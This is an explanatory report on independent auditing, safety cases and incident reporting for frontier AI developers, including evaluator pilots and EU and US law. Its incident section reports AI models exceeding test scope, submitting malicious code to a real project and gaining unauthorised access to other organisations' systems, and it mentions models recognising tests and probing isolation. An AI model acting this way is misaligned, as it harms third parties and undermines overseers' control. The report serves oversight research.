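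The other objection was that the case relied only on tests of the model. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about the organisation and its working methods. The missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines jet show why. The fault came from how the factory recorded its work, not from the approved design.

Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision, which may be unfair to a research paper. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the review method, so their praise for it isn't independent. They commended Google DeepMind for publishing the case and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. Google DeepMind had itself listed several weaknesses but maintained that the case would hold in the near future.

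The safety case, like METR's agreement with Anthropic, depends on what a model can't yet do. Barrett and colleagues point out that some of the abilities it lacks would also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to add them. They want a safety case to state what new evidence would invalidate it.

### How developers have responded

OpenAI accepts that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It argues that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

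In November, OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the isolation. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before its public release. During staff use, the company tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds. These measures belong mainly to the first two layers of the accord. Checking whether they work as described is part of the third layer.

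Anthropic has promised more than occasional reviews. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. This partly answers Gyges, but the developer still chooses its own evaluators, as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors before the experiment.

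OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a procedure for settling disputes.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

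NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, though he welcomes the pilot and considers the four groups good choices. OpenAI calls it a first phase, so the final terms could still match the promise.

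### Levels of assurance

A company can truthfully say that outsiders assessed it whether they read one document or spent four months in its offices. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such assessments. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks of the company that should work even if it tries to deceive the auditors.

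Brundage and his co-authors recommended the lowest level as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI, and the second level as an early goal for the leading ones. The higher levels need auditing techniques that researchers have not yet developed. Brundage now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, so he too has an interest in seeing it grow.

The levels resemble Britain's categories for checking bridges. Each level describes how thoroughly the auditor investigated, not how safe the company is. A careful audit could still find serious problems, and a clean report from a superficial audit would be little evidence of safety.

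### Incident reporting

Incident reports can reveal problems that an audit misses, as they do in aviation. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute reported that in one incident the model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

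Neither investigator was fully independent. Anthropic was assessing its own model. The institute had deliberately left internet access on during the test, which it no longer does, so it was partly reporting on its own decisions. The bureau that investigated Senator Cutting's 1935 crash had the same conflict of interest.

Preparing material for an outside auditor can also expose incidents that a developer missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed another set of records, which staff discovered in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those records contained the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

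Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but Claude may overlook the same things as the people and models that missed the problem before, so an outside reviewer should also examine a random sample.

All four tests came from the same supplier, and each was connected to the internet by mistake. A warning shared between companies could help the supplier's other customers, just as a warning shared between airlines might have helped the crew of TWA flight 514.

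### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the act doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside testing unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

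California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans, disclose how much they use outside evaluators, and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law, as first enacted, required outside audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it.

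A federal law is unlikely. Duball reports that Trump opposes one and that Congress can't agree. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules, and he doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. OpenAI's policy paper supports common rules on transparency, testing by public bodies before release, and independent assessments.

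Lawmakers could set rules about who may audit AI developers even before a new auditing profession forms or anyone agrees on how to measure the risk. The EU's Digital Services Act already has such rules for the largest online platforms, which must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result.

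### How far older fields are a guide

A financial auditor compares accounts with established rules about what counts as income or debt, but auditors of AI developers have few such rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies don't make standard claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself so that others can develop those methods.

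Her objection applies mainly to judgements about a model's future behaviour. An auditor can check whether a company's monitors were running last month, or whether it reported every incident it recorded, without a theory of loss of control. These audits could begin with the evidence companies already keep.

AI models change faster than company accounts or aircraft, so audits of them can go out of date sooner. An auditor's opinion on last year's profits stays useful after the year ends, but METR published its November review about 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. Checking a company's working methods gives longer-lasting results, provided the company uses the same methods on its next model. An AI auditor who arrives only at the end of development could understand a model as poorly as the FAA understood the 737 MAX's new software after delegating much of its work to Boeing.

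Auditors also face the problem that models increasingly recognise tests, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk report.

Experienced auditors are also scarce. Working 160 hours a month each, Apollo's six people will spend about 3,800 hours at OpenAI. Price Waterhouse spent 21,000 hours on the McKesson & Robbins accounts for 1937 and still missed the fraud. METR is one of the evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods could lead it to miss the same problem at two leading developers.
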